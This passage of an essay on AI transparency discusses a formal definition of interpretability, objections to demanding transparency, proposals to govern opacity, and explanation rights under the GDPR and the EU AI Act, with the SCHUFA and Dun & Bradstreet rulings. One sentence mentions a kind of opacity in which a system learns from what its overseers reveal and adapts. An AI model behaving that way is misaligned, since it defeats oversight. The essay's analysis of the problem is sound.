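For the scientist, the element that has to be transparent is the phenomenon itself. The regression has 81 weights that she can't interpret one by one, and XCON's rules prescribe actions without necessarily giving the reasons. A language model can propose a mechanism in words, as the AI co-scientist did for the spread of bacterial DNA, and she can test the proposal in a laboratory. The proposal doesn't show how the model arrived at it, so the model's steps remain opaque to her. A claim of transparency therefore has to name the element it refers to, since she can have an explanation of the phenomenon without one of the model.

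### A formal definition

A mathematical definition could make such tests more exact. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer one called inference equivariance. (One of the colleagues is Termine, who also co-wrote the taxonomy of access, link and semantic opacity.) It compares two routes from an input to an answer. On one route, the model computes an output, which is then translated into the user's terms. On the other, the input is translated first and the user works out the answer herself. The model is interpretable to her if both routes give the same answer for every input:

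τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here x is the input, m is the model, h is the user's own reasoning and τ is the translation.

In the paper's example, a model takes two numbers about a picture and outputs a third. For the input (0, 0), it outputs 1. Suppose the first number is translated as "the digit is a one", the second as "it is red", and the output as "it is even". The user is then told that the digit is neither a one nor red. If the only possible digits are zero and one, she concludes that it is zero, and therefore even, which matches the model's translated output.

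The definition has three strengths. It includes the user, so a model can be interpretable to one person and not to another. It makes the translation part of the claim, which answers McDermott's worry about misleading names. It also allows for degrees, because the two routes may agree for only some inputs. For example, a clerk who believes a late payment always lowers the estimate can predict the direction of the loan network's response for the refused applicant, but not for the borrower with $150,000.

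Barbiero and colleagues point out that checking the definition directly is intractable. Agreement on some inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on others, so someone would have to try every possible input. Even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰. They propose having the model first reduce its input to a small number of concepts, such as "red", and base its answer on those alone. With ten yes-or-no concepts, only 1,024 combinations remain. They prove that the check takes fewer steps than trying every input if and only if such a reduction exists and the translation of every concept is sound.

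The proof leaves much of the difficulty unresolved, because someone still has to establish that the variable called "red" is on for red things and off for all others, which is again a question about 10³⁰ pictures. The "only if" also assumes that the checker goes through a table entry by entry, but a person who knows the form of a function can check far fewer cases. If the loan regression and a clerk's method are both weighted sums of the same three inputs, four well-chosen cases are enough to show that they always agree, and for 81 inputs it takes 82. The advantage of linear models here is that checking agreement takes only one more case than there are inputs.

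Agreement on the answers doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose internal variable for "one" is on when the digit is a zero, and vice versa. A translation that swaps the two labels makes everything agree, so the formula holds even though the model's labels are wrong. They conclude that researchers need more information to choose between translations.

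The definition also leaves out two parts of the template. It sets no limit on resources, so a user who reasoned with a second copy of the network would agree with the original on every input without understanding it. It specifies no purpose either, so a clerk whose predictions always match the one-input regression on debt counselling passes the test but may still close a service that helps people.

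### Whether a relative notion is too permissive

Transparency depends on the person and the purpose, but a company can't make any system transparent just by choosing them to suit itself, because a relative claim can still be false. A dose of medicine may be safe for an adult and dangerous for a child, yet its safety for each is not a matter of opinion. Once a lender, for example, has said who should be able to find out what, and in how much time, others can test whether those people can do so.

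The main risk is that a transparency claim can be true but concern only a trivial purpose. For example, a vendor could truthfully report that its own engineers can check whether the program is running. SCHUFA's "completely transparent" score is a milder case, since the claim holds for the sum of the points but not for the reasons behind them. The template doesn't prevent such claims, but readers can use it to see what they leave out. It works best if the people who rely on the claim, or a legislature on their behalf, decide how to fill it in.

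### Whether anyone needs transparency

The philosopher Maya Krishnan denies that there is a black box problem to solve. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, discusses her paper of the same name, and a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* appears to give the same argument. She argues that terms such as "interpretable" are unclear, because people may want to understand an algorithm, its inner workings or the justification for its output. She also argues that an account of what caused an output may not justify it. Most importantly, she holds that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, so they should pursue those goals directly.

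*Bridging the Transparency Gap* cites a related warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a right to explanation could permit poor automated decisions as long as everyone receives an explanation, even one that doesn't help them challenge the result. They would prefer a right to better decisions, which regulators could promote by requiring companies to assess the likely effects of their systems in advance.

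Krishnan is right that transparency is a means, and the template reflects this by requiring a purpose. For some purposes, other means are better. A regulator who suspects discrimination can send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the lender's answers differ, she has evidence of discrimination without examining the model. A person can also rely on a well-tested system that she doesn't understand, as computational reliabilism holds.

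But some goals require understanding. An applicant can't contest the reasons for a refusal if she doesn't know them, however accurate the lender's model is on average. Direct tests also cover only the problems someone has thought of, which was the difficulty with the pneumonia model. Krishnan's argument therefore counts against a general demand for transparency, but not against demanding it for a specific purpose that nothing else serves.

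### Whether to govern opacity instead

Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, regard opacity as a structural feature of complex models, which may resist stable human understanding even if every detail is known. They propose to govern it instead of treating it as a gap to close. Their scheme has four levels:

- an account of how complexity produces opacity;
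- "apophatic" interpretability, named after the theological practice of describing God by what one can't say, which sets limits on what anyone may claim to know about a model;
- explanations that suit their audience and stay within those limits;
- institutions that monitor and audit systems and can refuse to use them.

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), an earlier proposal that Herrera co-wrote, recommends a similar sequence in which designers first remove accidental opacity, then set bounds on what remains, and finally rely on institutional oversight as the grounds for trust.

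Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that bureaucracies create processes that are opaque in Humphreys's sense, and that governments have used specialists, monitoring and audits to manage this opacity since the eighteenth century.

The proposal is reasonable if "full transparency" means that everyone understands everything about a system, which the template never requires. But governing opacity still takes a narrower kind of transparency, because an auditor has to find out something about the system. A statement about the limits of what people can know is useful only if it specifies who can't know what, as in "No one can predict this model's answer to an unfamiliar request without running it." An auditor can't act on "The model is structurally opaque" because it specifies neither.

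Oversight also depends on who carries it out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of opacity in AI governance. Changing what companies disclose or how oversight is organised can reduce four of them, including secrecy and complexity. Disclosure isn't enough for the other two. In one, the system learns from what its overseers reveal and adapts. In the other, the company controls every part of its own supervision, as with voluntary commitments, so nobody has an independent view and delegating trust to institutions doesn't solve the problem.

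### Explanations under European data protection law

European law is a useful test of the template because legislators and judges have had to decide who is entitled to know what. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), which had given a woman a low credit score that led a lender to refuse her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If the court had ruled the other way, the woman might not have been owed an explanation by either company, since the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated.

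The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", though the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

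An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data count as the same. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach. It confirmed that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. But neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the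 result.

This firmly counters the idea that publishing a model makes it transparent. It leaves open whether a simple formula would be enough, since the judgment concerns a complex one. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* made a similar point about linear regression before the ruling. A regression's weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson until someone explains which of them affected her result.

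The court also ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining a decision. A company that uses a neural network can try a few changes to find one that would have helped. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision can be intractable, but the court didn't ask for that.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. An Austrian law that generally let trade secrets override the right was incompatible with the GDPR. Another part of the same article separately covers whether the personal data are correct, and that part would help the SCHUFA customer with the disputed address record.

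In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that disclosure and "what if" explanations of the algorithms governments use both promise to empower individuals, but each makes people dependent in problematic ways. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. In the template, this changes the person from one applicant to the citizens as a group, and the purpose from contesting a decision to judging a policy.

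### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, accuracy and limits. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them this right.

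The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so it is less clear when it applies. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, so it can hardly have much effect before the high-risk rules apply.

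| Part of the template | Article 13 | Article 86 | GDPR after C-203/22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Deployer | Affected person | Person assessed |
| Purpose | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | Exercise her rights, according to the preamble | Express her view and contest the decision |
| Element | Capabilities, limits and output | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Personal data used, and how they led to the result |
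| Level of abstraction | Open | Open | Not just a complex formula or a list of every step |
| Resources | Clear instructions | Clear explanation | Concise explanation in plain language |
| Test | None stated | None stated | "What if" information may be enough |

All three rules specify a person and describe her purpose in more detail than most definitions in computer science do, but they give the least detail about tests. *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, which discusses a draft of the Act, criticizes the draft for giving no guidance on how to certify a system's transparency, which might leave certification to developers. Doshi-Velez and Kim's evaluations could fill this gap. For Article 13, researchers could give a bank's staff the instructions and some outputs, and record how often the staff use the outputs correctly.

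### Regression and rules in the definition of AI

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are supposed to clarify which systems those are. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and issued the final version in July. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*.

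The law firm Stevens & Bolton quotes an exclusion for systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* says these systems are excluded because, although they can draw inferences, they don't go beyond basic data processing. Read literally, the exclusion covers programs that help run a regression, but not necessarily a credit score that comes from one. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) reads it more broadly, as suggesting that regression methods themselves could be exempt.

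The guidelines are no clearer about rules. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* reports that systems are exempt if they automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. But according to Reed Smith, systems that reason from encoded rules and facts count as AI. The lender's list of four rules would presumably be exempt and MYCIN would not, although people wrote the rules in both. Data Protection Report finds no obvious logic in the examples.

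Like the received view, the guidelines sort systems by type and favour the same simple models. They define AI, not transparency, and a legislator may have good reasons to exempt basic statistics. But the definition also determines who can use Article 86. If the broad reading is right, an applicant whom a lender refuses using a forest of decision trees will be able to invoke it, but one refused using a secret logistic regression will not, even if neither knows anything about how the lender decided. The GDPR's right to an explanation has no such exception. It depends on how an automated decision affects a person, whatever type of model produced it.
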